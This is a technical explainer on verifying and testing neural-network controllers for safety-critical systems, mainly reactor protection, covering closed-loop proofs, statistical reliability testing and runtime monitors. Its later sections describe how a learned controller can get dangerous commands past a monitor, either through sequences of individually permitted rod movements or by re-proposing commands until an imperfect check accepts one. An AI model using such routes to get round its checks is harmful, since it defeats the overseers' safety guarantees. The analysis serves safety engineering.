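Published proofs about closed loops mostly concern small systems, and the worked examples in the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues have one or two state variables. The tutorial is mainly useful for showing how to put many control problems into one form. The verifier accepts only box-shaped regions, but the states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 rarely form a box, so the property "condition 3 holds or *h*(*x*) < 0" is checked over a surrounding box instead. The verifier's bounds can also guide training, which for a simulated drone produced a controller that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained only on counterexamples.

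FABRIC, the method of Akinwande and colleagues, follows the starting states forwards for most of the steps, then works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that might lead to them. If the two sets don't overlap, the loop is safe. A similar calculation works backwards from a goal to prove that the plant reaches it. The table compares the time for proving both properties with the time for working forwards only.

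| Plant | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | Forwards only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 3 layers of 50–200 | 20 | 2–3 s | 17–26 s |
| Car | 4 | 1 layer of 250–1,000 | 50 | 19–49 min | 9–13 min |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 layers of 32–128 | 10 | 1.6–2 h | 3–4 h |

FABRIC clearly helped only with the car. For the aircraft, it was faster at proving that the loop avoids unsafe states, but slower when the proof also included the goal. Even the faster method took more than an hour and a half to verify the aircraft's ten steps, which cover only one second of motion. The starting sets are also small. The car's starting position can vary by only 0.05 in each direction, in an area 24 units wide.

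Verifiers can also check barrier functions that are neural networks with hundreds of neurons. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified six barrier networks, the largest with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Verifying the largest took 145 seconds on an old graphics card, but a smaller one took 36 minutes because the verifier had to examine about three million regions. An older method based on the solver dReal needed 635 seconds for a network that the new method verified in under two seconds.

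One of the plants in these results is a cart with a hinged pole, which has four state variables. For plants like this, Vertovec and colleagues prove that at least one available action keeps the plant safe, but they don't prove that a particular controller chooses it. For a rod controller, someone would still have to prove condition 3 with the network's own output, or add a device that replaces unsafe commands.

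None of these plants is a reactor. A standard simple model of reactor power has seven variables, one for the neutrons and six for groups of nuclei that release neutrons after a delay. Fuel temperature, coolant temperature and the build-up of xenon, which absorbs neutrons, add more variables. Xenon changes over hours, and ten hours is 360,000 steps of a tenth of a second. Following the loop step by step looks hopeless over that many steps, so engineers would probably have to simplify the model or use a barrier function.

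### A drug-dosing controller proved for any number of doses

The clearest example of a full argument from a network's outputs to the safety of the system it controls comes from medicine. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to choose doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit *C*, however many doses the patient receives.

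In their model of the body, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is the dose times a constant *K*, which depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug. The property of the network is

*c* + *K* × *N*(*c*, …) ≤ *C* for every current concentration *c* from 0 to *C*

If *C* is 20 and *K* is 0.5, for example, a patient with a concentration of 12 may receive a dose of at most 16. The argument for unlimited time has three steps:

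1. When the network chooses a dose, the concentration is *c*, which is at most *C*.
2. All earlier doses have passed their peaks, because the time between doses is longer than the time to a peak. Their combined contribution can therefore only fall from *c*, while the new dose adds at most *K* times its size. The property keeps the total at or below *C*.
3. The concentration is therefore still at most *C* when the network chooses the next dose, and the argument repeats.

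A program called Vehicle translates one specification into queries for a network verifier, Marabou, and into definitions for the proof assistant Rocq. Marabou checks the network's property, which is linear, and Rocq handles the exponential curves and the repetition. Sirman and colleagues chose this split because they thought that accumulating over-estimates would prevent step-by-step methods from proving safety over unlimited time. Those methods can do so, however, for loops whose reachable sets stop growing. The split also makes the Rocq proof apply to any network that passes the check, because the proof treats the network as an unknown function with the stated property.

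The Rocq proof takes Marabou's answer as an axiom, so Marabou and Vehicle belong to the trusted computing base. The model treats the body as a single container, and nobody has evaluated how well the network treats patients. The theorem also seems to have a gap, because it adds up only the doses that the network gives. Any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is then left out of the total. The gap looks easy to repair, since leftover drug also falls over time, but it shows that a computer-checked proof can establish slightly less than its description suggests.

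The same approach might work for a reactor if engineers could find a similarly simple property. Finding one was easy for the drug because each dose has one peak and the model adds the doses together. But reactor power feeds back on itself through temperature and xenon, so the effect of a rod movement varies and cannot be written as a constant *K*.

### Faulty sensors

A closed-loop proof usually assumes that the network's input is the true state of the plant. To account for sensor errors, engineers let the input differ from the true state by up to a stated amount and prove the property for every difference within that limit. Li and colleagues give a general condition for bounded disturbances of this kind.

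In the example where the rods halve the power difference *d*, suppose the sensor is wrong by *e*. The next difference is *d* − 0.5 × (*d* + *e*) = *d*/2 − *e*/2. If *d* and *e* are both between −4 and 4, so is the next difference. *d* therefore stays in that range as long as the sensor error does, although it no longer has to shrink towards zero.

A stuck sensor is worse because its error has no limit. If the reading sticks at −1, the network raises power by 0.5 every second, and power goes from its target to 10 above it in 20 seconds. The network is responding correctly to a reading of −1, so the plant needs more sensors. With three, it could pass the middle reading to the network. If one sensor fails, the middle reading still lies between the readings from the two working sensors or equals one of them, so the proof for small errors applies again.

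If the network receives all the redundant readings directly, engineers have to prove that it works when any one reading takes any value. The EPR studies only had to model a failure in one channel because the voting logic treats all channels alike. Training usually gives each input different weights, so a network would need a separate proof for each sensor that might fail.

A stability proof for a classifier covers a faulty reading only if the reading stays within the proved distance of the recorded pattern. If a network approximates a calculation, the proved maximum error still holds for the faulty reading it received, but its answer may be wrong for the real plant.

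### Ageing plants

Fuel burns up, heat exchangers become dirty and rod drives may slow down while the network stays the same. Proofs about the network's outputs alone remain valid, but they may no longer be relevant if the reference calculation needs new constants or the recorded patterns no longer resemble the plant's behavior. A closed-loop proof can become invalid because it depends on the plant model.

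Engineers can allow for this by proving the property for a range of plants. Suppose the rods remove a fraction *g* of the power difference *d* at each step, and *g* may drift from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The next difference is (1 − *g*) × *d*, which is at most 0.7 times as large as before, so the loop stays safe. A verifier can treat *g* as an extra input. The proof then applies as long as *g* stays within its range, which engineers can check by measurement. With *g* at 2.2, the rods would overcorrect, and a difference of 1 would become −1.2, then 1.44, and continue to grow in size.

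The barrier itself sometimes has to change. If ageing means the rods can lower the growth rate by only 0.008 per second each second, instead of 0.01, the highest safe growth rate at full power drops from about 4.4% to 3.9% per second. A network that met the old barrier may then let the reactor reach a state it can't recover from.

In the drug-dosing system, patients differ in much the same way. The automatic network check uses each patient's constants, so it has to be run again for each patient, but the Rocq proof covers all patients. For a reactor, engineers could repeat the check whenever they update the plant's constants.

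### Retraining

Retraining can change the network's output even for inputs far from the new data, so engineers have to repeat every proof that involves the network. In a barrier function proof, only condition 3 involves the network, so they only have to recheck that condition. If it fails, a different barrier may still prove that the new network is safe.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid retraining when a safety proof fails. The controllers divide the plant's states into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each. When the reachable set touches an unsafe state, the method searches for other actions that would keep the plant safe. If it finds none, it goes back a step and searches again, because the harmful action may have come much earlier. For instance, a car approaching an obstacle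 may already be going too fast to stop.

The method then changes the action only in the cells that need it and resumes the proof from the earliest step the change affects. Kresse and colleagues used it to repair controllers for simulated cruise control, docking and driving tasks. An ordinary network doesn't allow such precise repairs, because each of its parameters can affect the output for many inputs.

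## How much testing can establish when there is no proof

The published proofs about neural networks in closed loops concern plants much simpler than a reactor. When no proof is available, engineers can still run a system many times to estimate how often it will fail. The lowest failure rate they can show depends on the number of tests and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### Probability of failure on demand

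A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the protection system to act, such as a loss of coolant. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system then fails to act. A system with a probability of 10⁻⁴ would miss one demand in 10,000 on average. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this measure suitable for systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as reactor shutdown systems. They suggest a failure rate over time for systems that control a process continuously.

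A program with the same inputs and stored values normally does the same thing every time, but it still has a probability of failure because the plant determines its inputs, and these vary randomly. The two-out-of-four vote whose designer forgot the circuit for channels C and D fails every time C and D vote for a trip and A and B do not. If one real demand in 5,000 is like this, the probability of failure on demand is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

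Trying to prove the vote correct would expose this error, however rare the case. But a successful proof doesn't give a probability of failure, because it doesn't establish how likely its assumptions are to be false. Littlewood and Strigini add that even if we knew a proof was wrong, the system's failure rate could still be anything from very high to very low. Measuring a low probability of failure doesn't prove the program correct, because some combination of readings may still trigger a fault.

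### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system with a higher failure probability is even less likely to pass them all. So to conclude with confidence *C* that the failure probability is at most *p*, engineers need *n* tests without a failure, where

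(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, or equivalently *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 10⁻⁴ and 95% confidence, this is 2.9957 / 0.000100005, which rounds up to 29,956 tests. When *p* is small, the number of tests is about 3/*p* for 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* for 99%.

| Failure probability to show | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95% at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|---|
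| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 57 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 5,700 years |

Confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure probability above *p* would have less than a 5% chance of passing. The chance that this particular system is good enough also depends on how likely that was before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

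If one test fails and engineers leave the software unchanged, they need about 47,400 tests in total to reach the same conclusion for 10⁻⁴. If they repair the fault, the count should start again from zero because the program has changed. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad repair could make the program much worse, and that only another long run without failures can give confidence in it.

These tests also do not measure the rate of spurious actuation, which happens when there is no demand. To show with 95% confidence that false trips occur less often than once in ten years, engineers would need about 30 years of real or simulated normal operation without a false trip.

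### What the tests have to be like

The formula is valid only if its premises hold. Kuball (2024), in slides for the utility EDF Energy, lists three for statistical testing: the tests are drawn at random from an operational profile, which is a model of how the plant will use the device; no test's result depends on earlier tests; and the testers detect every failure. Detecting every failure requires an "oracle", a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. The software also has to stay the same during and after the tests.

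The operational profile is hard to get right because serious accidents are rare and there is little data on them. Suppose fast leaks cause 1% of real demands but only 0.01% of test demands, and a program misses half of the demands they cause. Its failure probability is 0.005 in real use but 0.00005 in the tests. The program has a 22% chance of passing 30,000 tests. If it passes, engineers would wrongly conclude that its failure probability is at most 0.0001.

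An oracle can contain the same mistake as the program. If the pressure limit should be 2450 but both use 2540, the oracle counts every missed trip between those values as a success, and running more tests would not reveal the mistake.

Trip logic has memory, so each test has to supply a sequence of readings, and one test can affect the result of the next. Restarting the computer before each test makes the tests independent but misses faults that appear only after months of running, such as a counter that overflows.

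### The case against very low failure rates

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot show that the most critical software meets its required failure rate. Both were written with aircraft in mind, where a common requirement was 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

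They then reject two shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which uses the failures found during debugging to predict how reliable the program will become. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

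The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² inputs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. A feasible test also cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. If versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a thousand times more often than independence predicts, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failures.

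Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with no opinion, a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has this chance of running for another *t* hours:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. An observer must have already seen a billion hours without failure to have even odds of seeing a billion more.

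A good development process doesn't provide enough extra evidence either. If the process has succeeded in all *n* previous projects, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next project a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short.

These arguments are convincing for flight control, but reactor protection is an easier case. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can show very low failure rates when a system rarely receives inputs and can process them much faster in a test. If inputs arrived once a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to their aircraft target would take only 16 days. Demands on a reactor protection system are also rare, but each test has to reproduce a developing accident and may take minutes.

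### Prior evidence and the chance of having no faults

Readers often thought Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can show about software. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set one. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and they note that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. Computers are also now cheap enough to run huge numbers of tests on emulators. In three weeks, a thousand emulators could finish the 30 million one-minute tests needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁷. But doubts about the test equipment and the oracle would then matter more than the number of tests.

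They also recommend considering the probability that a program has no faults at all, which they call the "probability of perfection". This can make a modest number of tests much more informative. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program is perfect, and that if it isn't, it fails on one demand in 1,000. It then passes 3,000 tests. A faulty version had only a 5% chance of doing so, so the probability that the program is faulty falls from 10% to

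(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.55%

The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. The tests are less likely to expose a faulty version that fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but such a version is also less dangerous. In the worst case, the faulty version fails about once in 2,900 demands, and the chance of failure on the next demand is still only 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Without the initial 90%, the 3,000 tests would show only that the failure probability is at most about 10⁻³, with 95% confidence.

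The weakness of this calculation is the 90% figure. Proofs about the program are a good reason to raise it, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give nearly complete assurance about software for small, well-understood problems, but that "the set of these problems is now empty". The logic of a two-out-of-four vote surely belongs in that set today, though a whole protection system probably doesn't.

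Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. HARMONICS, a European research project on nuclear software, developed guidance that covers statistical testing, the probability of perfection, operating experience and Bayesian models. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, some parts were mature, but the combined approach still needed experiments and validation. Experts consulted for the NRC's *Research Information Letter 1001* concluded that neither testing nor an audit of the development process gives adequate assurance on its own.

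### The figure for Sizewell B

A reactor can need a probability of failure far below what testing can support. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million tests without a failure. British guidance at the time held that nobody could assume a probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

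The plant's design eased this problem by including two protection systems. Hansard's *Sizewell B*, from the official record of the UK Parliament, describes a primary system based on computers and a secondary system that is not. The 10⁻⁷ therefore probably refers to both together. If the primary system fails on one demand in 10,000, the secondary system may fail on at most one in 1,000 *of those demands*:

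10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

An accident that the primary system fails to handle may also be harder for the secondary system, so it isn't enough for the secondary system to fail on only one in 1,000 demands overall.

Several kinds of evidence supported the primary system. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, describes an analysis of the finished software. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can look for faults that random tests would rarely trigger. Ward also cites work at Nuclear Electric, the plant's operator, to show that the contents of memory chips match the source code. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a plan to test a representative set of the real equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The regulator would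 not consent to the software's use until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case.

This mixture is more convincing than any of its parts, but the 10⁻⁷ figure still depends on a judgement, not a measurement, of how rarely the two systems would fail together. A UK study group's report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), calls the reliability that anyone can demonstrate for software "quite modest" and advises against safety cases that depend on higher reliability. Yet the requirement for the later UK EPR design was 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

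### A language model that moves control rods

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to change a simulated reactor's power. Given the starting power and a target, the model outputs a final position, a start time and a speed for each of two groups of control rods. A simulator carries out the command and calculates the final power.

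The team trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples, then tested each in 2,000 new runs. The table gives the share of runs that ended close to the target power.

| Training examples | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More data made the model much better at this task. The version with the least data missed the target by more than 10% in 771 runs, while the version with the most data never did. The paper also gives a worst error of under 2% for the version with the most data, which can't be right because that version missed by more than 5% in 53 runs.

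The testing formula shows how much the absence of large errors establishes. With *n* = 2,000 and 95% confidence, the highest failure probability consistent with no failures is

1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

So large errors could still occur in 0.15% of runs, or about one in 670. A plant that used the model ten times a day might then have five or six large errors a year. Showing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴ would take 15 times as many runs. That is probably feasible in simulation, so the number of runs is the easier limitation to fix.

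Making the runs representative is harder. For power changes of less than 10%, only 86% of runs ended within 5% of the target, compared with 100% for larger changes. The overall rate of 97.4% therefore depends on the mix of tasks in the test. If a plant used the model only for small adjustments, about 14% of them would miss the target by more than 5%.

Every run also started from the same power and rod positions, with no equipment faults. The model issues one command per run and receives no feedback while the rods move, although Lee and colleagues call their test "closed-loop". The results therefore don't show whether errors would build up over a series of commands, which a closed-loop proof would have to establish.

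Lee and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their results are evidence that the model is reliable on the tested task in simulation, but not, by themselves, that it would be safe in a real plant. They did not test it with sensor faults, degraded equipment or multi-step procedures, and its output includes no estimate of uncertainty. They see it as a possible component of a larger system that includes formal verification, fault detection and supervision. In the near term, they suggest using it to propose commands, which an operator or supervisory system would check in a simulator before approving.

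### New conditions and retraining

Test results for any software apply only to the conditions of the tests. Engineers can sometimes allow for a change in how often each kind of demand occurs. If no kind becomes more than *k* times as common as in the tests, the failure probability can rise by at most a factor of *k*. If *k* is 5, a system shown to fail on at most one demand in 10,000 would fail on at most five in 10,000. But no value of *k* covers a kind of demand that was absent from the tests.

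A proof can fill this gap for fixed trip logic. The rule "trip if at least two channels are past the limit" gives a definite answer even in an accident that nobody anticipated, and the proof that the program follows the rule still applies. Engineers only have to check that the limit is still suitable. A network without such a proof has no equivalent rule, so its response to unfamiliar readings depends on how its parameters happened to fit the training data.

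Retraining causes a further problem, which experiments by Lee and colleagues illustrate. They trained another version of the model on 100,000 examples, half from the usual rod positions and half with the positions of the two groups swapped, and gave it the starting positions as inputs. They then tested it in 2,000 runs from each starting point.

| Version and starting positions | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% | Largest error |
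|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, usual positions | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% | Not stated |
| Retrained, usual positions | 67.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 10.5% |
| Retrained, swapped positions | 58.4% | 90.3% | 98.2% | 21.2% |

Even from the usual positions, the retrained model behaved differently. It met the 5% tolerance more often, but its rate of meeting the 1% tolerance fell from 92.0% to 67.3%, a drop too large to be chance. It also missed by more than 10% in about two runs. The original had no errors that large, but two runs could be chance. An engineer who had approved the original for precise control couldn't have relied on the old results for the new version.

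Changing ordinary software is risky too, but designers can confine a likely change to one module, as they did at Darlington, whereas retraining can alter a whole neural network at once. The count of failure-free tests and the record of operating experience both have to restart after each retraining, unless separate evidence shows that the old and new networks behave alike.

Developers may also retrain a network repeatedly until it passes. Suppose each attempt produces a network with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, and each network undergoes 29,956 new tests. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so after 14 attempts the chance that at least one has passed is 51%. To keep that chance at 5%, the developers would have to plan for 14 attempts in advance and give each network about 56,000 tests. Reusing the same tests would be worse, because the developers could gradually fit the network to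 them.

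## Using neural networks alongside a separately verified protection system

A reactor can use an unverified neural network if a separate system keeps the reactor safe when the network is wrong. Nuclear plants already separate ordinary control from protection. A network could therefore advise the operators or handle some of the ordinary control, while simple verified logic checks its commands or shuts the reactor down. Engineers would then need proofs only about the logic and the plant.

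The main attraction of learned controllers is probably that they could lower operating costs. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that very small reactors will make economic sense only if autonomous control makes them cheap to run. In its simulations, controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, followed changing power targets at least as well as a conventional controller.

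### A check between the network and the control rods

The usual design for this is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally proposed as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, with no guarantee of safety
- a simple safe controller that can handle dangerous situations
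- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

The reactor in the barrier function example had a power limit of 110%, and its rods could lower the growth rate of power by one percentage point each second. Suppose the reactor is at full power, and power is growing at 4% per second. If the rods start moving in at full speed now, the growth stops after four seconds and power peaks at 108.3%. But the network's command would keep power growing at 4% per second for one more second. Power would then reach 104.1% before the rods started to move in, and would peak at 112.7%. The monitor therefore blocks the command, and the safe controller moves the rods in.

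The monitor needs only the power, the growth rate and the speed of the rods for this calculation. The same check works for a network of any size, and engineers don't have to prove it again after retraining. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the check is meant to limit what the learned controller may do and doesn't make the controller itself easier to verify.

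The argument for this arrangement is that the reactor stays safe whatever the network does, provided that:

1. the check refuses every dangerous command
2. it acts early enough for the fallback to work
3. it does not depend on the network
4. the fallback makes the reactor safe from any state in which the check might call on it

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a version of this. At each step *t*, the check produces a set of permitted commands. Let α*ₜ* be an upper limit on the chance that this set contains an unsafe command. Let η be an upper limit on the chance that the reactor becomes unsafe even though the check has made no mistake, for example because the fallback fails. Then, for any network,

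probability of an unsafe state ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α*ₜ* + η

The limit still holds if someone replaces the network while the reactor is running, or if the network outputs the worst command in the permitted set. The hard part is making α and η small for a real plant.

### Dangerous commands that the check allows

A check can protect only against dangers that its designers anticipated. The monitor in the example limits total power. A network could make a series of rod movements that each pass the check and keep total power normal, but together shift power towards one part of the core until the fuel there overheats. Engineers can add detectors and limits for each part of the core, but only if they anticipate the problem. A conventional controller moves the rods in patterns that people have studied, whereas a network trained to optimise something else may find patterns that nobody has considered.

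Even a complete list of dangers doesn't help if the sensors can't reveal them. Suppose raising power is safe in one plant state and dangerous in another. Let δ measure how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the readings always differ. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of allowing the dangerous command and β is the chance of refusing the safe one. If a stuck sensor makes the two states look identical, a check that allows the safe command 95% of the time must also allow the dangerous one at least 95% of the time. Better software can't change this. The plant needs more sensors, or the check has to refuse both commands.

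A different problem arises if the check is itself a statistical test or another learned model, because repeated proposals can get a dangerous command past it. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands, and the network can keep proposing commands until the check accepts one. If the errors are independent and every proposal is dangerous, the chance that a dangerous command gets through is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after 50. Many planning programs try again after a refusal, so this can happen without malicious intent.

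The sum in the theorem is also hard to keep small. A check that runs once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year, so keeping the sum below 10⁻⁴ for the year requires α to average about 3 × 10⁻¹² per decision, which is far too low to establish by testing. An exact calculation like the one for the rods avoids most of this difficulty because, if its model of the plant is right, its results are wrong only when its readings are wrong.

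### Run-time monitors and the time to react

The check also has to act before it is too late for the fallback. For the rods, one inequality is enough to show this, but a neural network that serves as the barrier function for a more complicated plant may be too hard to verify for every state in advance. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, instead verify the barrier while the system runs, and only for states that it could reach soon. At each step, their monitor does the following:

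1. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. The monitor needs to know the limits on the controller's commands but nothing about how the controller chooses them.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check is finished.
3. Otherwise, the monitor finds where the barrier's boundary crosses the region. It verifies the barrier conditions there, one linear piece of the network at a time.
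4. If a condition fails, the monitor gives a warning, which can activate the fallback.

The monitor has to check further ahead than the time the fallback needs. Suppose the fallback takes 5 seconds and the monitor starts a check every 0.1 seconds. The guarantee requires each check to finish within 0.1 seconds, and its result then has to remain valid for another 0.1 seconds until the next result arrives. Each check therefore has to cover 5.2 seconds.

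Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite while staying in its line of sight. They used barrier networks of four sizes and started 323 runs from random states. For each barrier, the table shows the result of trying to verify it completely in advance and the number of runs in which the monitor gave a warning.

| Barrier network | Verification in advance | Warnings, looking 4 s ahead | 8 s ahead | 20 s ahead |
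|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 26 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Disproved in 6 s | 5 | 31 | 181 |

(For the network with eight layers, the published numbers of runs with and without a warning mostly don't add up to 323, so some of them must be wrong.)

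The monitor found faults in a barrier that the other tool couldn't verify or refute in two hours. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, while the satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds. However, an average doesn't show that every check finished in time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may slow down near the barrier's boundary, where there are more pieces to verify, and that the fallback may then come too late if the satellite is about to leave the safe region.

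A warning also means only that the barrier's conditions failed somewhere the satellite might have gone, not that the satellite was about to do something dangerous. Looking further ahead gives the fallback more time but produces many more warnings. With the two larger barriers, about half of the runs had a warning when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. Few reactor operators would tolerate so many warnings if each one caused a shutdown. The satellite model is linear and has only six variables, so the results are weak evidence of how fast such a monitor would run on a detailed reactor model.

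### Independence from the network

Wan and colleagues require that the network has no other route to the equipment and that the check uses no information supplied by the network. A check that took its fuel temperature from a network's estimate would break the second requirement. Shared sensors are a less obvious problem. If a detector sticks at a low reading, a controller that uses it may raise power while a check that uses the same detector fails to register the increase. Combustion Engineering avoids this by using different detectors for control and protection.

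A network can also weaken the protection system without any electronic connection to it, because the network affects the plant's state when something else fails. Accident analyses assume that power, temperatures and rod positions start within certain ranges. If a network keeps the plant at the edge of those ranges to produce more electricity, there is less time to react to the same accident.

When a neural network only gives advice, the operator has to check it, and it is hard to keep that check independent. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, warns that people may stop checking a system that usually works. It also points out that operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and notice when one malfunctions, which they can't do with a typical neural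 network. Conventional software could also check the advice, as it would check a command.

### Whether the fallback is safe

Reactors have an advantage over aircraft here because a reactor's protection system can drop the control rods and end the chain reaction, while an aircraft's backup controller has to keep the aircraft flying. But the fuel still produces heat afterwards, so the cooling has to work too. Some small designs make this easier. UNM-ISNPS (2026), a research institute at the University of New Mexico, trained neural networks to control a simulation of one such microreactor, whose liquid sodium coolant circulates without pumps.

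Shutting down is also expensive, so a plant would normally want a gentler fallback first, such as a conventional controller that brings power back to its target. Such a controller can recover only from some states, and engineers may be able to prove recovery for only some of those. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out that the size of this proved region limits how much freedom the learned controller can have. If the region is small, the safe controller has to take over often, even when the network has made no error. The paper's design enlarges the region by switching between several safe controllers as conditions change. It kept a mobile robot safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults, but a reactor would need its own proofs.

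### More demands on the same protection system

Even if the protection system works exactly as before, a network can make the plant more dangerous by causing more situations in which the system has to act. As a rough calculation,

accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

where an accident is a demand that the protection system misses. Suppose a plant has one demand a year and its protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. It then has an accident every 10,000 years on average. If a new controller causes three demands a year, the average falls to about 3,300 years. For 100 such reactors, this means one accident every 33 years instead of every 100.

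To compensate, the protection system would have to fail on no more than one demand in 30,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 90,000 tests without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the original figure.

The new demands may also differ from the ones engineers used for testing. If the network causes a rapid power swing once in ten years and the protection system misses one in 100 of these swings, this adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year. That is ten times the plant's original risk, even though the total number of demands has risen by only 10%.

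Proofs about the trip logic still hold during the new swings, but they don't show that the sensors respond quickly enough or that the trip limit is low enough to protect the fuel. Engineers would have to analyse those questions separately.

A neural network can cause demands on the protection system without controlling anything. In an example from the three regulators' paper, an AI system analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, which also trip the reactor. Someone who looked only at the AI system's direct role could easily classify it as unimportant for safety.

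The demand rate also weakens the claim that the safety argument doesn't depend on the network. In the theorem by Wan and colleagues, η has to cover every possible network, including one that forces a shutdown every day. With a protection system that fails on one demand in 10,000, such a network would have about a 3.6% chance of causing an accident within a year. Operators would remove it long before then, so the real risk is much lower. But to justify a lower figure, engineers need evidence about how often the particular network they use causes demands, and new evidence after retraining.

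As with false trips, showing a demand rate below one in ten years takes about 30 years of operation without a demand on the protection system. Thirty similar reactors could provide this evidence in a year if they all used the same network under similar conditions. Simulations can help, but a controller that follows a power target accurately, as the simulated microreactor controllers did, can still trigger demands.

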